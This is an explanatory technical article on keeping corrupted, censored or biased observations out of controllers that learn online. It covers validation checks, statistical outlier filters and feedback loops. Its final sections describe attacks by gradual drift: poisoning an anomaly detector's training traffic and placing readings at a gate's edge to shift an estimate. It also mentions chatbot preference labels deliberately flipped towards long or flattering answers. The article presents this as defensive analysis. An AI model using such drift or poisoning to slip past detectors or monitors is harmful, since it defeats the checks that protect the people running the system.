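# Filtering Corrupted Observations in Controllers That Learn Online

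## How a controller that learns online shapes its own training data

A controller is a program that repeatedly chooses actions affecting a system and observes the results. Examples include the software that sets the clock speed of a server's processor and the software that picks the advertisement on a web page. Many controllers follow fixed rules. Others contain an online learner, a model that the program continually updates with data that arrives while the model is in use. Engineers use this design when conditions change too fast to retrain a model elsewhere and then deploy it.

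A controller that learns online trains on data from the system it controls, so its actions affect what it observes. Those actions can therefore lead to bad training data, which doesn't happen when someone trains a model once on a fixed dataset. A filter is any rule that decides which observations enter a learning update. In an online controller, it has to handle bad data caused by the controller's actions as well as by broken sensors.

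### The learning loop

On each turn of the loop, the controller observes the current situation, known in the literature as the context, and uses its model to predict what the available actions would lead to. It acts on the prediction, measures the outcome, and updates the model with the new record, so the next turn starts from the changed model. From here on, "observation" means one such record: the context, the action taken, and the measured outcome or reward.

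*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for programs that learn on the servers of a cloud platform. One controller built on it, SmartOverclock, decides how fast to run a customer's processor cores. Every second, the controller reads hardware counters to get the number of instructions the cores complete per second, computes a reward from that number and the current clock frequency, updates its model, and sets the frequency for the next second to 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz. It cannot look inside the customer's software, so it uses the instruction rate as a proxy for the performance the customer cares about.

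Two fields that developed separately describe this loop in different terms. As Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), control theorists speak of a controller and a plant, while reinforcement learning researchers speak of an agent and an environment. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, and the reward is the number that scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning covers the general case, in which an action can change later situations and the learner has to weigh consequences many steps ahead.

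A bandit is a simpler problem. Each round reveals only the chosen action's reward, and the action does not affect later situations. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the page is the context, the advertisement is the action, and a click is the reward. Showing one visitor an advertisement for shoes does not change which page the next visitor opens.

A bandit learner still sees the result of only the action it takes, a difficulty that ordinary supervised learning lacks. A doctor who prescribes a treatment, for example, learns how the patient responds to it but not how the same patient would have responded to another. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses this example throughout and measures performance by regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If the best action has mean reward μ* and the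 action taken in round t has mean reward μ(t), the regret over T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(t) over all the rounds. A learner succeeds if its regret divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The obvious strategy of always taking the action with the highest average reward so far can leave a learner stuck on a worse action. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so the second is better on average. Suppose the learner tries each action once and then follows this strategy. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its first trial. The first action's average stays at 1/2, so the learner never tries the second again and, for as long as it runs, gets 1/4 less reward per round than the second action would give on average.

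The solution is exploration, which means choosing actions partly at random to learn about them. SmartOverclock follows its policy 90% of the time and picks a frequency at random the other 10%. Random exploration adds some loss because the learner sometimes tries actions it has good reason to think are poor, but Foster and Rakhlin prove that a well-chosen exploration rate limits the total loss, or regret. With A actions and T rounds, regret grows no faster than about A^(1/3) × T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

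Every reward in the two-action example is accurate. No sensor failed and nobody lied, and the learner still ends up wrong for good, because of the rewards it never collected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) gives this effect a compact form for a gate, a fast predictor that decides which proposed actions go ahead. Let p_cand(i) be the frequency with which option i comes up as a candidate and e(i) the probability that the gate executes it. The gate's training data then follows

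p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) × e(i).

Suppose two options come up equally often, but the gate executes the first every time and the second only once in a hundred times. The second then supplies a hundredth as many training records as the first. If the gate gave the second a low score by mistake, hardly any evidence arrives to correct it, and none arrives if e(i) is zero.

### Three sources of bad data

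The first source is faulty measurement. A misconfigured driver, or a hardware counter whose meaning changes between processor generations, can give the learner readings that don't describe what happened. Models usually keep learning and predicting from these readings. Wang and colleagues tested the effect by feeding SmartOverclock out-of-range instruction counts at random. When 5% of the readings were invalid, the customer's workload performed 17% worse. A simple range check, which discards any count below zero or above what the processor could physically achieve, restored performance to its best level.

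The second source is the controller's own action. A recommender system puts an article at the top of a list, and people click on it largely because it is at the top. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) lists this as position bias, alongside exposure bias, in which users never click on an item because the system never showed it to them. The clicks and missing clicks are real, but the error lies in inferring the reader's interest from them, because the system's ranking produced part of the signal that the learner treats as preference.

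The third kind of corruption is deliberate manipulation, in which someone chooses the errors for their effect on the policy. For example, an advertiser might run a script that clicks on his own advertisements so that the controller shows them more often. Theorists usually describe the strength of such an attack by a corruption budget, C, the total amount by which rewards are altered over a whole run. A budget of 50 could mean 50 false clicks in one afternoon or one a week for 50 weeks.

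Checks built for faulty measurements do little against distortion caused by the controller's own action. A validation rule checks an observation against stated requirements before the learner may use it. It typically tests whether the instrument could have produced the value, by checking that the value is in range, has the right type, and carries a plausible time. A click on the top-ranked article meets every such requirement, as would an instruction count from a healthy counter. The distortion is in the relation between the value and the action that preceded it, so a rule that reads only the value cannot detect it.

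Comparing new data with old data does not solve this problem. If the controller has ranked the same article first for a month, the old data contains the same inflated click rate, so today's inflated rate looks typical. An unusually low rate, recorded on the day the article slipped to fourth place, might even be more accurate.

*Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) separates methods that alter the sample in response to the fitted model, such as bandit algorithms, from settings in which the population reacts to the predictions. A controller's actions can have either effect. In the two-action example above, the payoffs stayed the same and the learner stopped sampling one of the actions. A recommender that gives people a taste for what it recommends has changed the preferences it is trying to measure. More exploration helps a great deal when only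 the sample has changed. It may not be enough when the population has changed, because the outcomes it collects can be influenced by earlier recommendations.

### Censoring, truncation and skewed feedback

Censoring means recording only that a value reached or exceeded a limit, not the value itself. On a bathroom scale that stops at 120 kilograms, for example, a reading of 120 means "120 or more". Truncation means losing all record of values beyond a limit. If the same scale printed nothing for anyone too heavy for it, its log would not show how many such people there had been. Censored data preserves that count. A filter that discards every reading at the limit therefore turns censored data into truncated data, unless it keeps a tally of what it discarded.

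Feedback is skewed when its errors lean in one direction and so do not average out. If a thermometer is off by up to a degree, high as often as low, the average of a thousand readings will be very close to the truth. If another thermometer always reads half a degree high, a learner's average will be half a degree high no matter how many readings it collects, and more readings will make it more confident in the wrong number.

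People who compare answers from a chatbot tend to prefer the longer one, or the one that agrees with them. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) treats both biases as common faults in preference data and tests a method for detecting them. The experiment introduced the biases deliberately, flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and, separately, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. A reader checking the labels one at a time would find little to object to, because any single preference for a longer answer may be sincere and correct, and the bias is visible only across many labels.

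### Why learning online raises the stakes

A bad record in an offline dataset can damage the model trained on it, but it cannot change the other records. A team can inspect the data, remove the bad record and train again. An online learner keeps acting without a pause for such repairs, so a bad update changes its next action, which changes the next observation, which feeds the next update. SmartOverclock repeats this loop once a second. Its developers also cannot examine the finished model before deployment, because it learns from a customer's workload whose properties nobody knew in advance.

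Errors that make an action look worse than it is tend to last longer than errors that make an action look better. If a glitch makes an action look better than it is, the controller takes that action more often, measures worse results than it predicted, and lowers its estimate, provided the later measurements are sound. If a glitch makes a good action look worse than it is, the controller takes that action less often and collects fewer of the measurements that would raise the estimate again.

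This problem can get worse over time. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) concerns decision rules that bias the data they collect. It reports a result by Wei (2021) that the best way to gather data under such a rule is to make the threshold for accepting a case stricter as learning progresses. That is sensible if the estimates are good by then, but if an error remains when the threshold tightens, the rule will collect less of the data that could correct it.

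*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender that starts with an unbiased model and keeps retraining it on outcomes that its own decisions influence. Each positive decision raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowered it by 20%. The predictions drifted away from the underlying quantity they were meant to track, and after roughly 10,000 steps the error settled at about 0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other. More data did not reduce the error. Because the model had learned to predict outcomes that its decisions had partly caused, it could still have scored well on an accuracy test using fresh data from the same feedback loop.

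### A small example: lending out processor cores

The calculations in later sections use a single numerical example. A customer of a cloud platform rents a virtual machine with 10 processor cores. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. In any short time window, the machine needs 2 cores with probability 0.5, 4 cores with probability 0.3, or 8 cores with probability 0.2. The mean need is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.8 cores.

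Before each window, the controller decides how many cores to leave with the customer and lends the rest to other work. After the window, it records the largest number of cores the customer used at once and updates its estimate of what the customer needs. This set-up simplifies *SmartHarvest*, a real system that Wang, Arya and colleagues (2021) tested on 10-core machines with 25-millisecond windows.

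Suppose the controller leaves the customer 5 cores and lends out the other 5. If the customer needs 2 or 4, the record is exact. If the customer needs 8, all 5 available cores are busy, and the controller records 5. With a different choice it would have recorded something else:

| Cores needed | Probability | Recorded if 3 are left | Recorded if 5 are left | Recorded if all 10 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
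| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

When a controller allocates 5 cores and all 5 are in use, the record of need is censored at 5, a limit set by the controller's own action. As far as the controller can tell, the need could be exactly 5 or any number up to 10. The counter works, and a range check passes the record because 5 lies between 0 and 10. Someone who knew that the only possible needs were 2, 4 and 8 could infer that the need was 8, but the controller does not know that.

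For simplicity, the example assumes that the need in each window does not depend on earlier windows or on how many cores the controller leaves, so it remains a bandit problem. On a real server, work that the customer could not finish in one window might spill into the next, and this would become a reinforcement learning problem.

### The order of work

A filter for such a controller should first check each observation against pass-or-fail requirements such as range, type and freshness. Statistical outlier filters should come next, because they work badly while impossible values are still in the data. The next step is to test for action-dependent rejection by examining the retention probability, which is the chance that an observation passes the filter given its context, action and outcome. If this probability varies with the action, the estimates need correcting before the policy relies on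 them. Some corruption will still get through, so the step after correction is to choose a learner that tolerates it. Monitoring comes last and continues for as long as the controller runs, because every change in the policy changes the data that reaches the filter.

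## Checking each observation before the learner sees it

A hard check passes or fails an observation under a rule that an engineer wrote in advance from knowledge of the instrument, such as "instructions per second cannot be negative." Hard checks need no trained model, which is a good reason to run them before any filter that does. *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data* (Zhao, Birke and colleagues, 2021) describes a chicken-and-egg problem with learned filters: it takes a good classifier to pick out bad labels, but a classifier trained on bad labels may be a poor one. The paper's system assumes a small first batch of data with only clean labels, which a controller that has just started on an unfamiliar workload does not have.

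The data should be tested as well as the trained model, because model tests can miss errors in the data. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, an early Google paper on the subject, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that input errors can cancel any gain in speed or accuracy from better algorithms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes how model tests miss such errors in a pipeline that retrains every few hours or days. Each new model has to perform well on a held-out sample of recent data before it replaces the old one. A bug that corrupts the training data has probably corrupted that sample too, so the bad model passes and then does worse in production.

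### How SOL keeps unchecked data out of the model

SOL, the framework on which SmartOverclock runs, places a check between collecting data and learning from it. A developer who builds a controller in SOL has to write a function for each of these steps:

1. CollectData reads the counters and returns one data point.
2. ValidateData examines that data point and returns true or false.
3. CommitData stores the data point, with its time, for the model to use. SOL takes this step only if ValidateData returned true.
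4. UpdateModel trains the model on what CommitData has stored.

UpdateModel takes no arguments, so SOL never passes it a raw reading. A developer could still bypass the check by saving readings inside CollectData and training on those, so a reviewer should look for that.

SmartOverclock reads its counters every 100 milliseconds and updates its model once a second, which allows about ten readings per update. The developer sets the smallest number of valid readings that an update needs and the longest time to wait for them. If enough readings pass in time, SOL updates the model and asks it for a prediction. If not, SOL abandons the round and sends a cautious default decision to the part of the program that acts. (Separate safeguards watch the model's accuracy and the customer's performance.)

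Written out for instructions per second, or IPS, SmartOverclock's range check is

0 ≤ IPS ≤ maximum frequency × maximum instructions per cycle.

Suppose a processor runs at up to 2.3 gigahertz and can complete at most 4 instructions per cycle, which limits it to 9.2 billion instructions per second. A check against this limit rejects a reading of 11 billion but accepts a reading of 5 billion, even if the true number was 2 billion.

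Wang and colleagues ran their bad-reading experiment on an artificial workload that receives a batch of heavy computation every 100 seconds, runs it as fast as possible and then idles. Faster cores help only while a batch is running, so the controller has to learn when to speed them up. The experiment measured performance as the time taken to finish a set number of batches. When 5% of readings were bad, performance fell by 17% without the rule but did not fall with it. At much higher fault rates, too few readings pass the rule for the model to make predictions, so the controller returns the cores to their normal 1.5 gigahertz.

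These faults were the easiest to catch because every injected value was out of range, so a range rule could find them all. They also occurred at random, so discarding them removed data evenly across frequencies and phases of work. The experiment is good evidence that a few wild values can do real damage to a learner, and that losing a small random share of readings does almost no harm. It doesn't show how well the rule would handle a counter that reads 30% low, sticks at one plausible number, or fails mostly at one clock speed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to how far anyone can validate individual readings.

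### What each check catches and misses

A fuller set of checks covers some of those cases. The table shows six of these checks applied to the 10-core machine from the earlier example, in the order a filter should run them.

| Check | A bad record it stops | A bad record it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and units | The word "five" where a number belongs | 8 hardware threads in a field meant for cores |
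| Physical range | 12 cores in use | 4 cores in use when the truth was 2 |
| Timestamp and age | A count from ten windows ago | An old count with a fresh timestamp |
| Driver error code | A read that the driver marked as failed | A wrong count with no error code |
| Consistency between counters | 6 cores busy and 6 idle | 6 busy and 4 idle when the truth was 5 and 5 |
| Executed action | A log entry of 5 cores left when the customer had 3 | 5 cores used out of 5 left when the need was 8 |

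A schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of each. The schema check comes first because later checks can compare a value with a numerical limit only if the value is a number. Tools for this kind of check are now ordinary products, and *PrismaDV* (2026) lists offerings from Amazon, Databricks and Google. It also reports that engineers using these tools write rules one column at a time, cover only some of the columns in a wide table, and add rules mostly after something has broken. In the interviews for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), practitioners described automated tests for value ranges, expected fields and the share of missing data. One had written tests to stop the whole pipeline when data quality falls below a set level.

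The schema should include units because a type check cannot detect a change in them. If a driver update changes gigahertz to megahertz, the numbers grow a thousandfold and the range check will probably catch the error. But many processors have two hardware threads per core, so if an update changes the unit from cores to threads, a customer using 4 cores appears to be using 8, which the range check would accept on a 10-core machine.

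The best recent evidence on the limits of range checks comes from a controller that doesn't learn. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied the software that routes traffic across a large cloud operator's network. Wrong inputs to that controller caused more than a third of the major outages over five years. In one case, a new version of the programs that gather reports from the routers did not wait for every router to answer, so the resulting map of the network lacked about a third of the available capacity. The operator checked that neither the map nor any region in it was empty, and the map passed. The controller then computed the best routes for a network much smaller than the real one, which caused congestion.

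Tighter limits can reject valid readings. The operators told Krentsel and colleagues that rules based on past values sometimes discard unusual but valid inputs, for example when a disaster disables many routers at once. A hard range should therefore exclude only values the instrument could not have measured and leave unusual ones to the statistical filters. An online learner needs unusual readings more than most programs do because it is meant to adapt to them.

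For the age check, a record needs both its measurement time and its arrival time, because a reading that waited in a queue looks new if only the arrival time is recorded. SOL uses timestamps to detect delays in its own loop, and attaches an expiry time to every prediction because a prediction can also go stale before the controller acts on it. Timestamps also help with duplicates. Krentsel and colleagues found a router bug that sent some messages twice, with one of the two, at random, giving a count of zero packets. The zero count would pass both the range check and the age check, but a filter can test for different counts from the same interface for the same interval, which cannot both be right.

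Age limits can also introduce bias when rewards arrive late. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose, among other things, the top article on the MSN news site. People click on clickbait quickly, so a learner that trains on rewards as they arrive will favour it for a while. The Decision Service removes this early advantage by waiting the same length of time after every decision before releasing the record to the learner. This doesn't help with rewards that arrive later, so the wait has to be long enough to capture rewards from the slowest action worth learning about.

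Error codes take little effort to check, though they cover only the faults that the driver's programmers thought to detect. Developers can easily forget to check them, because a failed read often still returns a number. SmartMemory, another controller built on SOL, decides which parts of a customer's memory to keep in fast storage. It reads access bits, which the processor sets when a program touches a page of memory, and clears them after each scan. If the driver returns an error code because it could not read or clear some of the bits, ValidateData rejects the sample. A bit that the driver failed to clear would make an unused page look busy at the next scan.

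Consistency checks compare measurements related by physics or bookkeeping, so they can catch errors that look plausible on their own. On a network link, the bytes sent from one end should equal the bytes received at the other. On a processor, the cycles spent working cannot exceed the total cycles, and the instructions completed cannot exceed the working cycles times the maximum per cycle. This last limit is stricter than SmartOverclock's fixed ceiling. If the 2.3-gigahertz processor from above spent nine tenths of a second halted, its ceiling for that second was 0.92 billion instructions, so the reading of 5 billion is impossible.

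Real counters never agree exactly, so the check needs a tolerance. In a production network, Krentsel and colleagues found that the counters at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% on 95% of links, and they set the tolerance at 5%. The load implied by the controller's traffic estimates differed more from the measured load, by up to 15.3% on 95% of links, so a mismatch on a single link was weak evidence of a bad input. Their system instead measures how widespread the mismatches are, because a faulty counter affects the links next to it, whereas a wrong traffic estimate affects every link along the route. After two weeks of calibration on data that the operator believed sound, the system flagged an input only if fewer than 71.4% of links agreed to within about 5.6%.

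Krentsel and colleagues ran this system beside the live controller for four weeks without letting it intervene. It raised no false alarms and caught the only known incident of wrong input, though one incident is weak evidence for a detection rate. In simulation, it detected every traffic estimate that was off by 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the router data missing or corrupted. Any such check can miss an error that shifts both measurements together or stays within the tolerance. For example, a counter that always reads 3% low will always pass a 5% test, and its feedback will stay skewed.

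The acceptable rate of false rejections depends on what happens after each one. Krentsel and colleagues regard even 1% as too high, because each false alarm goes to a human operator. At one decision every five minutes, 1% would be about three false alarms a day. SmartOverclock, at ten readings a second, would lose 8,640 good readings a day at the same rate, but this would have little effect if the losses were spread evenly.

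### Recording the action that the system carried out

An observation pairs an outcome with an action, so it can be wrong even when the measurement is perfect. The controller proposes an action, but a safety layer may change it, a person may override it, or the command may fail.

Suppose the lending controller decides to leave the customer 5 cores, but the command fails and the customer has only 3. The counter then records 2 cores half the time and 3 cores half the time, an average of 2.5 against a true mean need of 3.8. If the log lists the action as 3, a record of 3 is visibly at the limit, so the need may have been higher. If the log lists it as 5, the same record looks like an exact measurement with two cores to spare, which hides the censoring. The remedy is to read back the number of cores the machine actually assigned and store it next to the number the controller requested.

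Storing only the executed action is also a mistake. MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story in place, overriding the learner's choice, and Agarwal and colleagues observe that typical systems record only the override. The Decision Service records the context, the learner's chosen action and the probability of that choice at the moment of decision, then attaches the reward when it arrives. The probability matters because a common method of estimating how a different policy would have done divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. Suppose the learner would have put a story on top with probability 0.1, but an editor locks it there for every visitor. If the log pairs the editor's story with the learner's probability, the estimate counts each click ten times, although each should count once because the story was certain to appear.

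If the proposed and executed actions differ, which one should the learner train on? Researchers on safe reinforcement learning have worked on this question because their systems often put a safety layer between the learner and a robot or vehicle. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out four answers found in the literature:

- pair the reward with the proposed action;
- do the same, but subtract a penalty when the proposal was unsafe;
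- pair the reward with the executed action;
- when the proposal was unsafe, train on both the penalised record and the executed one.

Pairing the reward with the executed action accurately records what happened. However, some algorithms, called on-policy, assume that their current policy generated every action they train on, and the safety layer's action did not come from that policy. Off-policy algorithms don't make this assumption. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) makes the same distinction, requiring an on-policy learner to store the action it proposed but allowing an off-policy learner to store either the proposed or the executed action. By storing its proposal, the on-policy learner in effect treats the safety layer as part of its environment.

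Two systems store both. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the executed action to train its critic, which estimates how good an action is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that if the safety layer steps in often, the actions used to update the policy drift away from those the system performed. Storing both takes one extra field and keeps either one available if the algorithm changes later. The lending controller, which estimates the customer's need, should learn from the executed number because that number limits what the counter can show.

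### What to do with a record that fails

The simplest response is to drop the record, as SOL does. This is harmless when failures are unrelated to the quantity being learned, but they are often related. Controllers on a cloud server run at lower priority than the customer's work, so they tend to fall behind when the machine is busy. Suppose the lending controller leaves all 10 cores with the customer, so nothing is censored, but half the windows in which the customer needs 8 cores yield late records that fail the age check. The remaining records are all correct, but their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for needs of 2, 4 and 8 cores. Their mean is (1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8) / 0.9, or about 3.3 cores, while the true mean is 3.8.

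A validity mask keeps the record and adds a flag to each field, 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, so the learner can use the good fields and ignore the rest. Its advantage over dropping whole records grows with the number of fields. If a record has 20 fields and each fails independently 1% of the time, about 18% of records have at least one bad field and would be dropped. However, a mask requires a learner that can handle gaps. It also doesn't help when the invalid field is the outcome, because the record then has no reward to learn from.

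Holding the last value means filling the gap with the most recent valid reading. This is often reasonable for choosing the next action over a short gap, but it is the worst option for training because it pairs an old outcome with a new action. For example, if SmartOverclock raises the clock from 1.5 to 2.3 gigahertz and the next reading fails, the held value is the instruction count at 1.5 gigahertz, so the model learns that the faster clock brought no benefit. If the fault lasts for ten readings, the model trains on the same error ten times. A program that holds values should keep them out of its equivalent of CommitData.

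The last option is to skip the update. Skipping whenever any reading fails is too strict. If each update uses ten readings and 5% of readings are bad at random, 40% of updates would contain at least one bad reading. Dropping the bad readings and updating on the rest loses only the 5%. As a compromise, SOL skips an update only when too few valid readings are left, but the right minimum is hard to know in advance. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes the same dilemma on a larger scale at Meta, where blocking retraining too often leaves stale models in production and blocking it too rarely lets broken ones in. Staleness harms an online controller sooner, because the controller must follow conditions that change within seconds.

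For most controllers, the sensible combination is to drop or mask individual corrupted values, skip the learning update when too few values remain, and reuse old values only for choosing actions.

### Keeping the rejected records

A filter should write every rejection to a log that the learner never reads. In the late-record example above, the surviving data contains no sign of a problem. The log would show how many records the filter rejected and that the rejections cluster in busy periods, and someone could then correct the estimate or fix the delay.

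The log is also the only way to discover that a rule is wrong. If a new processor generation completes more instructions per cycle than the old ceiling allowed, the range check will discard the best readings. An engineer who has the raw values can then correct the limit and replay those readings. Similarly, early in the MSN deployment, Agarwal and colleagues did not correctly trace the cause of a faulty model until they could reproduce a live run in full.

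*Compounding Physical RSI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-learning system that checks whether each recorded attempt at a task uses standard formats, whether what the robot saw lines up in time with what it did, and whether the instruction, scene and actions are coherent with one another. Segments that pass are added to the training data. The system flags incomplete or unstable attempts and uses them only to diagnose where the robot fails, because a failed grasp is useful evidence about the robot but a bad example to imitate.

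Each entry in the rejection log should hold the raw value, the context, the proposed and executed actions, the probability of the proposed action, both timestamps, and the name and version of the check that failed. Storing every entry in full may take too much space. For example, scanning the memory of a single 16-gigabyte virtual machine at SmartMemory's fastest rate produces 100 megabytes a minute, or 144 gigabytes a day. A controller with that much data can count all rejections by action and by check, and store full entries for only a random sample. The sample has to be random because the first hundred rejections each hour, for instance, would mostly reflect whatever goes wrong at the start of the hour.

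## Setting statistical filters for outliers

Hard checks let through values that are possible but suspicious, such as a reading of 8 cores for a customer who has used 2 in every window for an hour. The counter may have failed, or the customer may have started a large job. A statistical filter judges such a reading by comparing it with other readings or with a prediction. Unlike a correct range check, it will sometimes discard good data.

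### Five common filters

The best-known rule rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. It works badly on small batches because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. In a batch of n readings, no reading can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. For ten readings, about the number SmartOverclock collects for each update, that limit is 2.85, so the rule would never reject anything.

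A few outliers can greatly inflate the standard deviation but usually have little effect on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For response times of 96, 98, 100, 103 and 400 milliseconds, the median is 100, the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 3 and 300, and the MAD is 3. In normally distributed (bell-shaped) data, half of all readings lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745, or multiplying it by 1.483, estimates the standard deviation. Here the estimate is 4.4 ms, which puts the 400 ms reading about 67 standard deviations from the median, whereas the ordinary formula puts it only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean.

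A prediction-error gate compares a reading with the learner's prediction. Engineers often attach one to a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity by keeping an estimate of it and a variance, P, that measures the estimate's uncertainty. If the measurement noise has variance R, the gap between a new reading and the prediction should have variance P + R. The gate rejects the reading if the size of the gap exceeds a set multiple of √(P + R). Otherwise the filter moves the estimate towards the reading by P/(P + R) of the gap.

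The other three filters limit the influence of extreme readings without judging whether each one is genuine.

| Filter | Rule | Bad data it withstands | Cost on clean, normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | Reject a reading more than 3 × 1.483 × MAD from the median | Just under 50% | Rejects 0.27% of readings |
| Prediction-error gate | Reject a reading more than 3 × √(P + R) from the prediction | No fixed share | Rejects 0.27% if P and R are right |
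| Clipping | Replace a reading below L with L, and one above U with U | A share ε shifts the average by at most ε × (U − L) | None if the limits are wide; otherwise extreme readings count for less |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest share α, then average the rest | A share α at each end | About 6% more variance when α is 10% |
| Median-of-means | Split the readings into k blocks, average each block, take the median of the averages | Fewer than k/2 bad readings in all | Up to 57% more variance |

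The third column gives the share or number of bad readings that a filter can tolerate, however extreme they are. A corruption budget instead limits the total size of the errors. The trimmed mean and median-of-means produce an average, so they suit a learner that keeps an average reward for each action. A model that trains on individual records needs one of the first three filters.

### Skewed rewards

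The figures in the table apply to symmetric data, but many rewards are not symmetric. Suppose an action gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 1. In a batch of 100 observations with exactly five 20s, trimming the top 5% leaves 95 zeros and an average of 0. Some batches contain more than five 20s, so a few survive trimming, but over many batches the trimmed average is still only about 0.18. If a second action always gives a reward of 0.6, the learner will choose it and lose 0.4 per round on average, and more data will not correct the mistake.

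The other filters have trouble with this reward too. Its median and MAD are both 0, so a filter based on the MAD rejects every 20. Clipping at 10 halves the mean to 0.5. The result of median-of-means depends on the block size. With ten readings per block, about 60% of blocks contain no reward of 20, so the median is usually 0. With 20 readings per block, the typical block contains exactly one, and the median is 1, the correct value. However, the larger blocks tolerate less corruption, because 200 readings make only ten of them, and bad readings in five blocks can corrupt the median.

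The core-lending example has the same problem. Suppose the controller leaves all 10 cores with the customer for ten windows and records a need of 2 cores in five of them, 4 in three and 8 in two. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the filter rejects anything above 3 + 3 × 1.483, or 7.4. It discards both 8s, although both are correct. The remaining values have a mean of 2.75 cores, while the true mean is 3.8.

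A learner can sometimes correct for this kind of bias. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for systems that rank items by clicks, some of which may come from bots. It takes the median of each block and then averages the medians, the reverse order of median-of-means. Each observation is 1 for a click or 0 for none, so a block's median is 1 only if most of the block is clicks. With a true click rate of 0.1 and blocks of three, this happens 2.8% of the time, so the uncorrected estimate would be 0.028. The algorithm then finds the click rate p that would produce that figure. For blocks of three, it solves 3p² − 2p³ = 0.028 and recovers p = 0.1.

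This correction works because a single number, p, describes the whole distribution of clicks. There is no such formula for a reward whose distribution has an unknown shape. On a small sample, the corrected estimate is less precise than a plain average even when the data is clean. With 300 clean observations at a click rate of 0.1, the corrected estimate from blocks of three has a standard error of about 0.031, against 0.017 for the plain average. Ghaffari and colleagues describe the robustness as having no downside on clean data, which is true of how fast their bound on regret grows.

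### Gates that follow the learner's own prediction

A further weakness of a prediction-error gate is that when the learner's estimate is wrong, the gate can reject the readings that would correct it. Suppose a controller estimates a server's response time at 100 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms, so a three-sigma gate accepts readings from 85 to 115 ms. If the true response time then jumps to 130 ms and stays there, the gate rejects the first new reading. The estimate therefore stays at 100 ms, and the gate keeps rejecting readings of 130 ms indefinitely.

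The same gate accepts a series of false readings that are each 10 ms above the current estimate. If each accepted reading moves the estimate by a tenth of the gap, the estimate rises 1 ms at a time, from 100 ms to 130 ms after 30 readings. The gate therefore admits a gradual false change as large as the sudden true change it rejects.

Adjusting the cutoff reduces one problem only by worsening the other. The next table assumes ten normally distributed readings a second and an attacker who places every reading exactly at the edge of the gate.

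| Cutoff | Good readings rejected per day | Readings needed to move the estimate from 100 to 130 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 39,300 | 30 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2,300 | 20 |
| 4 standard deviations | 55 | 15 |

A properly configured Kalman filter can escape the lock-in. Its variance P grows with every reading it rejects, because the true value may have moved, and the gate widens as P grows. If P + R starts at 25 and grows by 1 per rejected reading, it reaches 100 after 75 rejections. Three standard deviations are then 30 ms, and the gate accepts a reading of 130. Many home-made gates have a fixed width and lack this protection, as does a Kalman filter with its growth rate set to zero. Widening does not help with the gradual series, which never triggers a rejection.

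### Attacks by gradual drift

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied this weakness in anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal activity looks like and flag the rest. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* used traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across all the links, and it flagged traffic that departed too far from them. A simulated attacker who planned to flood one route the following week first added varying amounts of extra traffic to that route while the detector was collecting training data, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

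On clean data the detector missed 4% of floods. An attacker who added an average of 4% to the traffic on the route's links doubled that rate, and one who added 10% raised it to 24%. An attacker who instead increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of escaping detection. The detector dropped the traffic it had flagged before each weekly retraining, but this did not help because the previous week's model, which did the flagging, had already learned from some of the attacker's traffic.

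The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than for the one-week attack. In *ANTIDOTE*, a fuller study, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested the slow attack on synthetic traffic because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. As a defence, they also built a new detector from the robust statistics described above. It looks for the patterns with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance, and sets its alarm threshold from a median and a MAD. They report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector and that it performed about as well as the old one on clean traffic.

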